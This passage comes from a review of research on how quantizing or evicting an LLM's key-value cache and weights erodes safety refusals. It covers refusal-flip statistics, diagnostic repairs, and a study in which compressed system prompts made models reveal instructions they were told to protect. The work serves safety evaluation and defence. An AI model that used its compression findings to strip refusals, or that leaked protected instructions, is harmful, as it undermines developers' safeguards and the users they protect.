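| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% | 3.70 → 4.08 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% | 5.30 → 6.66 |
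| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% | 6.86 → 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% | 7.73 → 11.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 2,589 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 6.52 → 44,985 |

Mistral-7B is the study's main example of a silent failure, because its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the model refused 328 requests before compression and 322 after, a difference that could easily be chance. After compression, it complied with 50 requests it had previously refused and refused 44 it had previously answered. Mixtral stopped refusing a tenth of the requests it had refused before and started refusing the same number of others.

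This is the same pattern as in Kaya's 8-bit copies, where many labels changed but the overall rate did not. It suggests that many AdvBench prompts are near Mistral's decision boundary. When Xu and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, the share of lost refusals fell from 15.2% to 0.6% at the same bit-width. The instruction probably moves prompts farther from that boundary, so the same rounding error flips fewer decisions. Mistral fails the strict standard of making the same decision on every prompt, but the results don't show that it became more compliant.

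Yi-1.5-9B at three bits is a better example of lost safety. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 17 percentage points, and on XSTest it lost 23.5% of its refusals of unsafe prompts. It wrongly refused 2.0% of the safe prompts both before and after compression, so its replies had not simply turned into nonsense. Its perplexity rose by 26%.

The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show why a test of lost refusals should also include safe prompts. At three bits, the model lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals, which Xu and colleagues describe as resisting collapse. But it wrongly refused 30.4% of safe prompts, up from 7.6%, and its perplexity rose to 31. At two bits, every model in the study wrongly refused safe prompts and lost refusals of unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, refused 85.2% of the safe prompts and lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models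 can no longer tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Larger models held out longer. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B each lost 1.2% of their AdvBench refusals at three bits, then 50.0% and 98.4% at two.

### Qwen loses much more than its refusals

Qwen-2.5-7B supplies the most dramatic figure, but its loss is neither silent nor specific to refusals. Its perplexity reached 1,803 at six bits and about 45,000 at four. (Xu and colleagues write that perplexity rose 1,803-fold at six bits. In fact 1,803 is the perplexity itself, and the increase is 277-fold.)

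Compression damaged Qwen's ability to follow formatting instructions before it had much effect on refusals. At eight bits, Qwen lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals, but it failed 23% of the IFEval prompts that it had passed at full precision. At six bits, its IFEval pass rate had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

The labels also become hard to interpret. By WildGuard's labels, four-bit Qwen complied with about 90% of harmful AdvBench requests and refused 97.2% of safe XSTest prompts. A model that had only lost its ability to refuse would not refuse safe prompts. The human annotators counted nonsense as refusal, and their labels still largely matched WildGuard's, so some of the harmful replies probably did contain real help. But when a model has broken down this badly, we can learn little about refusal in particular from its refusal rate.

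Qwen also lost refusals in a standard production setting. Xu and colleagues served it through vLLM and sent it 100 AdvBench requests. At 16 bits, it refused 99. It lost 7 of those refusals with an FP8 cache in the e4m3 format, and 30 with the coarser e5m2 format. In a conference abstract, they describe the e5m2 result as roughly 150 times worse than their simulated 8-bit rounding.

Between 1 and 2, the FP8 format e4m3 can store numbers in steps of 0.125, and e5m2 in steps of 0.25. Both formats give each number its own exponent, so a large coordinate doesn't make the steps coarser for small ones, and the largest errors fall on the largest coordinates. Outliers that reduce the precision of their neighbors therefore probably didn't cause this loss. Qwen's unusually long keys are a likelier cause, since they turn small relative errors into large score errors.

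Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default, but they tested four other models and did not measure refusals. The FP8 result comes from a single model that is exceptionally easy to break.

### Keys, values and garbled replies

The damage to refusals came mostly from rounding the keys. Rounding only the keys to four bits eliminated 475 of Qwen's 515 refusals, rounding only the values eliminated 3, and rounding both eliminated 465. Xu and colleagues report that keys alone account for 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of nine models.

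Some of those percentages are based on very few replies. Gemma lost one refusal with rounded keys and one with both rounded. Mistral-Small lost two with rounded keys and none with both, so no percentage can be calculated for it. In Mistral-7B, rounding the values caused nearly as many flips (29) as rounding the keys (38), and rounding both caused 50. In the ninth model, Phi-3.5-mini, rounding the values caused more flips (17) than rounding the keys (11). The squared error of the keys was also 4 to 87 times that of the values, so these comparisons are not between errors of equal size.

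Rounding LLaMA's keys to three bits flipped 18 refusals, but rounding both keys and values flipped only 8. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts where only the key-rounded model complied. Its replies averaged 1,137 characters, and the original model assigned them a low perplexity of 2.7. With both keys and values rounded, the replies averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra error garbled the text and that WildGuard counted garbled text as refusal. Short refusals in unusual words could produce similar figures, so the evidence isn't conclusive. If the explanation is right, extra damage to a model can make its refusals look better preserved.

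### Do refusals lie in weak directions?

Xu and colleagues propose that refusals depend on a few directions in which the model's vectors are unusually small. Let h be a vector with d dimensions, and let S be a subspace with r dimensions that determines refusal. Write Π_S h for the part of h that lies in S. The energy ratio α compares the average squared size per dimension inside S with the average over the whole vector:

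α = (‖Π_S h‖²/r) / (‖h‖²/d)

If compression adds noise of equal strength in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio in S is

SNR_S = α·SNR_full

Suppose the noise has 1% of the squared length of h, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector is 100. If α is 0.01, the ratio in S is 1, so the noise there is as strong as the signal. Perplexity might still barely change, because it depends on many directions.

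In their abstract, Xu and colleagues present it as a finding that refusals are 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the full vector. That would follow if α were between 0.001 and 0.01, but they did not measure α. They chose this range because it would explain the observed gap between perplexity and refusals. As they note in their proof, α isn't necessarily small just because refusal depends on few directions. If those directions carry more than average energy, α exceeds 1 and refusals are better protected than the rest of the vector.

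A low signal-to-noise ratio wouldn't show whether decisions flip, either. Xu and colleagues derive the familiar formula Φ(−m/σ) for the chance that noise flips a refusal, where m is the refusal's margin and σ is the noise along the decision direction. The formula doesn't include α.

They report one measurement of error along a refusal direction. They computed this direction for Qwen and Mistral by Arditi's method and rounded the cache of each model's most sensitive layer to three bits. The error along the refusal direction was 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of 8.2. Most of this difference comes from the total length of the error, which was 131.7 in Qwen and 29.2 in Mistral. The error along the refusal direction was 5.7% of the total length in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral, a ratio of less than two.

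The meaning of this projection is also unclear, because the refusal direction is in the residual stream, while the error is in keys and values, which have far fewer coordinates in both models. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they matched the two. Even in the residual stream, movement along a refusal direction predicted Kaya's results poorly.

### One wide channel sets the step for all

The second part of the explanation, about outlier channels, has better support. These channels set the rounding step for every channel that shares their scale. With b bits and a range of R, the step is R/(2ᵇ − 1), and the average squared error per coordinate is about a twelfth of the squared step.

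Suppose refusal depends on a channel with a range of 1, and it shares a scale with an outlier channel that has a range of 20. At four bits, the step is 20/15, or 1.33, which is larger than the refusal channel's entire range. The formula gives a squared error of 0.148. With its own scale, the refusal channel would have a step of 0.067 and a squared error of 0.00037, which is 400 times smaller.

Proposition 1 of the study generalizes this calculation. If R_c is the range of channel c and R is the largest range of all, giving every channel its own scale removes the following share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

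1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

In the example, separate scales remove 1 − 1/400, or 99.75%, of the error if refusal doesn't depend on the outlier channel. If refusal depends only on the outlier channel, they remove none, because that channel already sets the shared scale. If it depends on both channels, they remove 1 − 200.5/400, or about half, where 200.5 is the average of 1 and 400.

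The number of bits cancels out of the formula. The formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly within each step, which isn't quite true in the example. If the refusal channel is centered on zero, every value in it rounds to zero, and the channel no longer carries any information. Yet for evenly distributed values, the squared error is then lower, at 0.083 instead of 0.148.

The proposition is correct about squared error, and it addresses which channels the error falls on, which TurboQuant's theorem leaves out. But the proposition doesn't show that refusals depend on particular channels, or that flips decrease in step with the error.

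An ablation on Qwen's first layer gives some evidence that it matters which channels are rounded. Xu and colleagues rounded only selected channels to 3 bits. Rounding the 5% with the largest values flipped 16.1% of AdvBench refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none. Rounding the half with the smallest values also flipped none, while rounding a random half flipped 49.3%. In this layer, the small channels seem to matter little for refusals, which would be unexpected if refusals depended on weak signals.

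### A test with twenty prompts

Xu and colleagues turned the channel argument into a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). They round one layer at a time to three bits, leave the others at 16, and look for the layer where this flips the most refusals. In that critical layer they compare a shared scale with separate scales for the channels:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

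In Qwen, rounding layer 0 alone flipped 68.8% of refusals with a shared scale and 31.2% with separate scales, a relative reduction (PCR) of about 55%. In Mistral, the critical layer is layer 3, where rounding flipped 34.2% of refusals with a shared scale and 7.9% with separate scales, a PCR of 77%. Yi has no single critical layer, since 33 of its 48 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone.

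In all 465 cases where compression made Qwen stop refusing an AdvBench prompt, the new reply differed from the original at the first token. In Mistral's 50 cases, the first difference came anywhere from the first token to the 31st, with a median of six, so its compressed copy often starts with the same words as the original.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion abstract by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes a model's place between these extremes to its post-training recipe rather than its architecture. But the eleven models differ in architecture, original training data and post-training all at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

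The PCR is meant to identify the right repair. If it is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, the repair is Group-64, which gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. If it is below 30%, the repair is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits. Models in between need a mixture. Finding the repair takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Xu and colleagues report these repairs, with the share of AdvBench refusals lost.

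| Model | Bits | PCR | Repair | Lost before repair | Lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 54.5% | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 100% | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 75.0% | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 87.5% | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
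| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 50.0% | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 88.9% | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 76.9% | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 | 70.0% | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% |

The repairs prevented 52% to 98% of the losses in every model except LLaMA, which had almost none to prevent, and mostly did so with little downside. On OLMo-2, a model outside the original study, Group-64 reduced losses on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58% to zero.

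Qwen's repair closely resembles the one Domb and colleagues used to restore the perplexity of its long-context version, which protected the keys of the first and last layers. When Xu and colleagues scanned Qwen's layers on AdvBench with one shared scale per layer, the first and last layers were also the only ones to flip more than 2% of refusals. So compressing the cache at Qwen's layer 0 may damage the model's behavior in general, including its refusals.

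### Does the diagnostic predict the repair?

Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right direction of repair for every model. This is a weak test, because all eleven models have a PCR of at least 50%. When PCR is below 30%, refusals supposedly depend on the outliers themselves and finer scales should not help. The study therefore contains no clear case of this failure mode, one of its three, though it sometimes treats Qwen as one.

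The recommended fix for Qwen depends on which prompts are used for the measurements. On AdvBench, Qwen's PCR is 74.2% and only two layers are highly sensitive, so by the published thresholds Group-64 should be enough. But at four bits, Group-64 reduced the losses on AdvBench only from 90.3% to 88.2%, while protecting the first two layers reduced them to 1.9%.

LLaMA is a poor fit too. Its PCR is 70%, but Group-64 increased its lost refusals by 45.8% in a 3-bit test on the study's own prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to refusals being spread over many layers, yet only three of LLaMA's 32 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone, compared with 12 in Mistral. In another test, on 200 AdvBench prompts, Group-64 cut the share of refusals LLaMA lost from 100% to 21.5%, so the increase may be a quirk of the study's smaller prompt set. That set is so small that Gemma's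 PCR of 100% is based on three lost refusals.

PCR is also a poor predictor of how large the benefit will be. In eight models at two bits, Xu and colleagues replaced their rounding with KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale. KIVI prevented 96.8% of Gemma's losses and 97.2% of Mistral-Small's, but only 22.1% of DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's PCR was 87.5%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and the share of losses prevented was 0.14.

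In two tests, KIVI preserved far more refusals even though it distorted the cache more. In Qwen at four bits, it reduced lost refusals from 90.3% to 13.8%, while the mean squared error of the cache rose from 0.59 to 0.78. In Phi-3.5-mini at two bits, lost refusals fell from 98.0% to 46.0%, while the error rose from 0.39 to 0.79. Each comparison used the same model, prompts and number of bits.

### Rotation helped three models and hurt one

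The test with rotation is the refusal test most similar to the methods with distortion bounds. Xu and colleagues applied a Hadamard transform to the keys and values of each attention head, as in QuaRot, and then rounded them as before. The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals lost.

| Model | 4 bits, unrotated | 4 bits, rotated | 2 bits, unrotated | 2 bits, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
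| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 10.7% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.0% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

At two bits, rotation helped the model with the highest PCR most and hurt the one with the lowest. Xu and colleagues explain that rotation mixes the outlier channels with the others. This helps when refusals depend on the small channels and hurts when they depend on the outliers.

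The mechanism is plausible. In the earlier example, rounding without rotation stored the outlier of 14.80 exactly, whereas rotation spreads some of the error to it. With TurboQuant's 2-bit values, a coordinate that makes up nearly the whole key comes back about 12% too small on average. If attention relies on that coordinate, the rotated key can work worse despite its lower distortion.

But Qwen at two bits is weak evidence for this, because its perplexity was already about 53,000 without rotation, so the comparison is between two versions of a broken model. At four bits, where the PCR ordering would again predict the least benefit for Qwen, rotation reduced Qwen's lost refusals more than any other model's. Gemma's recovery at two bits is impressive, and Group-64 and KIVI achieved nearly the same. But Xu and colleagues report only lost refusals for the rotated models, not perplexity or refusals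 of safe prompts, so it is uncertain how well the rotated Gemma wrote otherwise.

### No refusal tests for near-optimal quantizers

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a refusal test of a cache compressed with TurboQuant, QJL or RaBitQ. Xu and colleagues list vector quantization among the methods they have not tested. Kurtić and colleagues tested TurboQuant only on retrieval, reasoning and coding. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* measures accuracy, speed and memory.

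The Hadamard test is only a rough substitute for TurboQuant. It spaces its levels evenly between the smallest and largest coordinates, while TurboQuant places them closer together near zero, where rotated coordinates are most common. *PolyKV* (2026), which describes a compressed cache shared by several agents, lists TurboQuant's three-bit levels as ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152 standard deviations. At two bits, if 512 coordinates follow a bell curve and share one evenly spaced scale, the squared error is about a third of the squared length, compared with 11.7% for TurboQuant.

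TurboQuant would therefore probably preserve more refusals at two bits than the rotated caches in the table. Xu and colleagues expect their diagnostic to carry over to vector quantizers, because they think the fragility is a property of the model. A low distortion bound alone is unlikely to be enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, since its long-context version broke under rotation-based methods too. The layers that vLLM's TurboQuant setting leaves uncompressed happen to include the ones that Qwen's refusals depend on, but nobody seems to have checked whether Qwen still refuses with that setting.

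### Dropping tokens from the cache

Other behavioral studies concern eviction, which saves memory by deleting the keys and values of some tokens. Deleted tokens receive no attention, so distortion bounds for quantizers don't apply. The results still show how compression can remove one behavior while leaving another almost intact.

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Their system prompts (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) combined a defense, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, with a directive, which told it how to answer. They compressed only the system prompt's cache, then either gave the model a task that the directive covered or asked it to reveal its instructions.

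With the defense placed first, the models generally kept following the directive even when most of the cache was gone. But as compression increased, they began to reveal the text they were supposed to protect. At the highest compression they revealed less, because too little of the text remained in the cache to repeat. A developer who tested only whether the models followed the directive would have seen almost no problem.

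The leaks happened mainly because of which tokens the methods deleted. StreamingLLM and SnapKV removed far more of the defense than of the directive. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two parts, the directive suffered instead. K-Norm came closest to deleting equally from both parts, but this was not enough because it often deleted the wrong tokens within each. Protecting selected keywords and spreading deletions more evenly over the instructions each reduced the leaks at the same overall compression.

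*AnchorKV* (2026) aims to preserve refusals by adjusting which tokens the eviction method FastKV keeps, using a precomputed direction in the key vectors that indicates harmful content. Using the keys fits the finding that damage to them accounts for most lost refusals. But the adjustment has to be the right strength, and at the strongest setting tested, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than with FastKV alone.

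Eviction can also look safe on one set of tasks and not on another. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) measures how often eviction makes the result of a request materially worse than it would be with the full cache. For a Llama model, with a limit of 5% on such cases, SnapKV qualified as safe on LongBench when it kept 75% of the cache. On RULER-32K, a set of long-text tests, none of the compressed settings qualified.

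## Do quality scores reveal lost refusals?

Lower distortion often goes with better average scores, but a good average score can't rule out lost refusals. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 calls for a refusal, and compression makes a model comply with half of those. Only 0.05% of all its outcomes change, so the average score can stay high.

Five lost refusals on a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts would lower a model's score by 0.05 percentage points. If the model handles 70% of the prompts correctly, its score has a standard error of 0.46 points, about nine times that drop. Giving both versions the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. If compression changes 400 other results, each as likely to improve as to get worse, the number of correct results will typically change by about 20, enough to hide the five lost refusals. On a test of 200 harmful requests, the same compressed model would lose about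 100 refusals.

Perplexity also dilutes the effect of lost refusals because it averages over all tokens. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it barely changed when Mistral-7B lost refusals. If refusals make up a thousandth of all tokens, and compression makes each of those tokens 7.4 times less likely, perplexity rises by only 0.2%.

Many quality tests contain no harmful requests at all. They can reveal lost refusals only if the same damage also makes ordinary replies worse.

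### Quality and refusals in 51 versions of six models

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quality scores reveal lost refusals, using 51 versions of six models with up to seven billion parameters. Of the 45 compressed copies, 34 use llama.cpp's GGUF formats, ranging from about eight bits down to two. The other 11 are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounding.

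Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a reply with a reference answer, and with a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. A copy counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than two points while its refusals fall by at least ten points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth, the 2-bit Mistral-7B, narrowly exceeded the limit on quality loss.

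| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
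| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2-bit) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (2-bit) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies include seven of the nine hidden dangers. Two others, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and safety together. The remaining two are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that lost 90% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues compressed its cache to four bits.

A simple check for repetition might have caught the two copies with the largest losses, both of Llama-3.2-1B. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same data, attributes their higher BERTScores to degenerate, repetitive output, which would mean that the text got worse while the score improved. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with losses of 12 to 23 points, are better examples of a silent failure.

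The 3-bit result depends on how one counts refusals. According to labels from Kadadekar's main judge, a Gemma model, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, below the ten-point limit. The same judge did confirm changes of up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels.

Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for instance, correlated positively with refusals in three models and negatively in the other three. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 35 of the 36 pairings would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated. If each sign were a coin toss, all six models would agree in only 1 pairing out of 32. Each correlation also uses at most nine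 versions of a model. The split counts against a strong relationship that holds in every model, but Kadadekar rightly treats the hidden dangers as the main evidence.

An earlier comparison of three 4-bit methods on two models, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), shows a similar reversal. For Mistral-7B, AWQ gave the best results on both safety and factual questions, while QUIK had the worst factual accuracy and poor safety. For Llama-3.1-8B, QUIK was the safest of the three but the least accurate, at 65.5% compared with 67.2% for AWQ. The gap is small, but someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the safest copy of Mistral and passed over the safest copy of Llama.

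Likelihood doesn't rank compressed copies by safety either. In Kaya's tests of Qwen2.5-3B, the average log-likelihood per token fell by 0.265 with the MXFP4 format and by 0.144 with the default 4-bit format, but only the default 4-bit copy became significantly more harmful.

### What internal measurements miss

As an alternative to quality scores, Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on the original models and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. The refusal direction in every copy had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even in the copy whose refusal rate fell 68 points. Changes in the first token's entropy and in the model's calibration also didn't separate the bad copies from the others.

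The refusal direction can stay the same while refusals disappear, because it is the difference between two averages. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along this direction, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses above 5. If compression lowers every value by 6, the averages become 4 and −6. The typical harmful request no longer triggers a refusal, but the difference is still 10, and the cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression is still 1. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on length, so it would stay at 1 even if the difference halved.

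For the fourth measurement, Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These "safety-associated" neurons took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference far too large for chance, but the ratio was about the same in copies that failed and copies that didn't. This fits Kaya's finding that errors of equal size can push refusals in opposite directions. With only 17 models in the comparison, though, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

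In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) report the reverse mismatch, in which internal signals changed but behavior didn't. They used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state makes available for later output. Among those words, they counted the ones about danger and refusal, and the ones that signal compliance, just before the reply began. They calculated how often a harmful prompt produced more of the counted words than a harmless one that sounded alarming.

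In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit weights lowered this probability for danger words from 0.895 to 0.854 and raised it for compliance words from 0.597 to 0.644. Both changes suggest a less safe model, but the compressed copy refused slightly more of the harmful prompts (40.3%, up from 38.3%) and gave slightly fewer harmful replies (18.8%, down from 20.4%). Prosvirnin and colleagues see such shifts as an early warning of weaknesses that other attacks might expose. They didn't test the copies with stronger attacks, so the shifts could equally be harmless.

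### A screen based on how refusals are worded

Kadadekar had more success with the wording of the refusals. Copies that refused less often also tended to lose their standard opening, vary their openings more and write longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four changes relative to the original model:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
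- the entropy of the openings, which measures how evenly the model uses them
- the average length of a refusal

In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. The index rescales the size of each change by the smallest and largest changes in the study. It then adds up the rescaled changes, giving more weight to those that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. This copy scored 0.43. A cutoff of 0.10 flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies, including all ten in the table above. The number of different openings alone would have flagged nine of the ten.

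The weights, scales and cutoff all come from the same 45 copies, so the index needs recalibration before use on other models. When Kadadekar refit the weights and scales with one copy left out at a time, the index still flagged all ten. But other copies of the same model remained in the data each time, and the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Even with independent data, catching ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating for a different family of judge, for models of 13 billion parameters or more, and for prompts in other languages or spanning several turns.

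Recalibrating the index wouldn't help with a copy that never refuses, because it has no refusal openings to measure. When Kadadekar applied the index to published replies from Vicuna-13B, which had refused none of 100 requests, the score was 0.0, nominally the lowest risk. The program flagged the data as missing, but a version without that check would have passed the model. The index also requires the compressed model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

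### Audits that disagree

Researchers disagree about whether compression weakens refusals. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that compression can either increase or decrease refusals, and that 4-bit models sometimes stay as trustworthy as the originals. *Q-resafe* (2025) concludes that every method it tested made models less safe. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) calls ordinary quantization "usually safety-neutral".

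Two other audits each found mixed results. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B would comply with unsafe requests and with requests to deceive. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports the share of safe replies to harmful English prompts.

| Audit | Models | Formats | Change after compression, in percentage points |
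|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7B | GGUF, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | Refusals −12 to −68 in nine copies with stable quality |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Four methods at 4 or 2 bits | Safest 4-bit method differs by model |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit AWQ | At 4 bits, attack success unchanged or lower in seven models, +17.5 in SmolLM3-3B |
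| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8-bit, AWQ, plain 4-bit | Unsafe requests fulfilled: −1.3, −3.7, +4.3. Deception: +4.3, +2.7, +11.0 |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six, 1.7B to 9B | 8-bit, 4-bit NF4 | Harmful replies at 4 bits: 0 to −2.9 |
| *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, GPTQ | Safe replies: Gemma +0.7 and +0.5, Llama −2.6 and −4.6 |
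| Kaya | Three, 3B to 4B | Default 4-bit | Compliance +6.2 in one model, −10.3 in another |

Some of these differences may be noise. The safe replies of Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of about three points in each version, so a drop of 2.6 or even 4.6 points isn't strong evidence. Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 prompts per test and gave no confidence intervals. If we treat the two versions' results as independent samples, the rise in unsafe replies is 1.4 standard errors and the rise in deception is 2.7.

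### Why the results differ

Compression damages some models more than others. Prasad and Pal found the clearest damage in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A weakly trained model probably has more refusals close to the decision boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-1.7B refused only 38% of harmful prompts in *Silent Alarm* but barely changed at four bits.

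The format affects refusals even when the number of bits is nearly the same. By the judge's labels, the refusal rate of Kadadekar's Q4_K_M copies never moved by more than 2.7 points, and Kaya found no significant shift with this format either. In *Jagged Robustness*, plain 4-bit rounding made Qwen3-4B fulfil more unsafe requests, while AWQ made it fulfil fewer. The model's ability to follow ordinary instructions fell by 5.7 points with AWQ and by only 1.0 with plain rounding, so anyone using that test to find the less safe copy would have chosen the wrong one. However, scores on real users' harmless requests fell most with plain rounding, by 8.3 points, so the choice of quality test also matters.

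Even copies made with the same method can behave differently. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original. Kaya's GPTQ copy of a model with the same name complied 5.2 points less often with disguised harmful requests. The two researchers used different software, prompts and scoring. AWQ and GPTQ also adapt the rounding to their calibration text, which Kadadekar doesn't specify. If that text contains no refusals, these methods do nothing specific to preserve what refusals depend on, but the two studies can't separate this cause from the others. GPTQ can also damage a model so badly that any quality test would reveal it. Kaya had to discard a copy of Qwen2.5-3B whose log-likelihood had fallen by 9.3 per token.

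The choice of judge and test setup can change the measured rate of unsafe replies more than compression does. In one test by Agnihotri and colleagues, the uncompressed Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests. In another test, which used prompts from the same benchmark but a different judge and setup, it fulfilled 35.9%. Unsafe replies again increased at four bits in the second test, by 8.2 points, which makes a real effect more likely. But comparing rates across audits means little when the baselines differ by 21 points.

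Counting refusals by their wording can be even worse. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase matching and judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. It typically answers harmful requests by saying they are illegal and offering an alternative. Phrase matching found no refusals in its replies, while the judge rated about a third of the replies as harmful.

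Judges can also mistake a broken model for an unsafe one. With plain 4-bit rounding, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its replies were highly repetitive, up from 3%. This damage did show up in quality tests, as the model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

Random sampling adds disagreement between single runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the model refused in some runs and complied in others. Prasad and Pal found that decisions flipped at rates of up to 53% at temperature 1.0, even when average attack success changed only modestly.

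The losses an audit can find depend on its prompts. In *Jagged Robustness*, deception rose more than unsafe compliance, perhaps because many of the deception prompts are morally gray and therefore closer to the model's decision boundary. Kharinaev and colleagues wrote 1,067 difficult questions that exposed safety losses an existing benchmark had missed.

They also tested a Llama model from which the refusal direction had been removed. Its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, was indistinguishable from the original model's, presumably because choosing the safe answer from a list doesn't require refusing anything. But its accuracy on factual questions fell from 68.4% to 58.7%, so in this case the change showed up in a quality score and not in a safety score.

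## What can establish that a compressed model still behaves like the original?

The strongest assurance comes from storing the original weights exactly or using the original model to correct every change in the output. Other evidence comes from testing the compressed model on a set of prompts and inferring how it will behave on the prompts people will write.

### Storing the same numbers in less space

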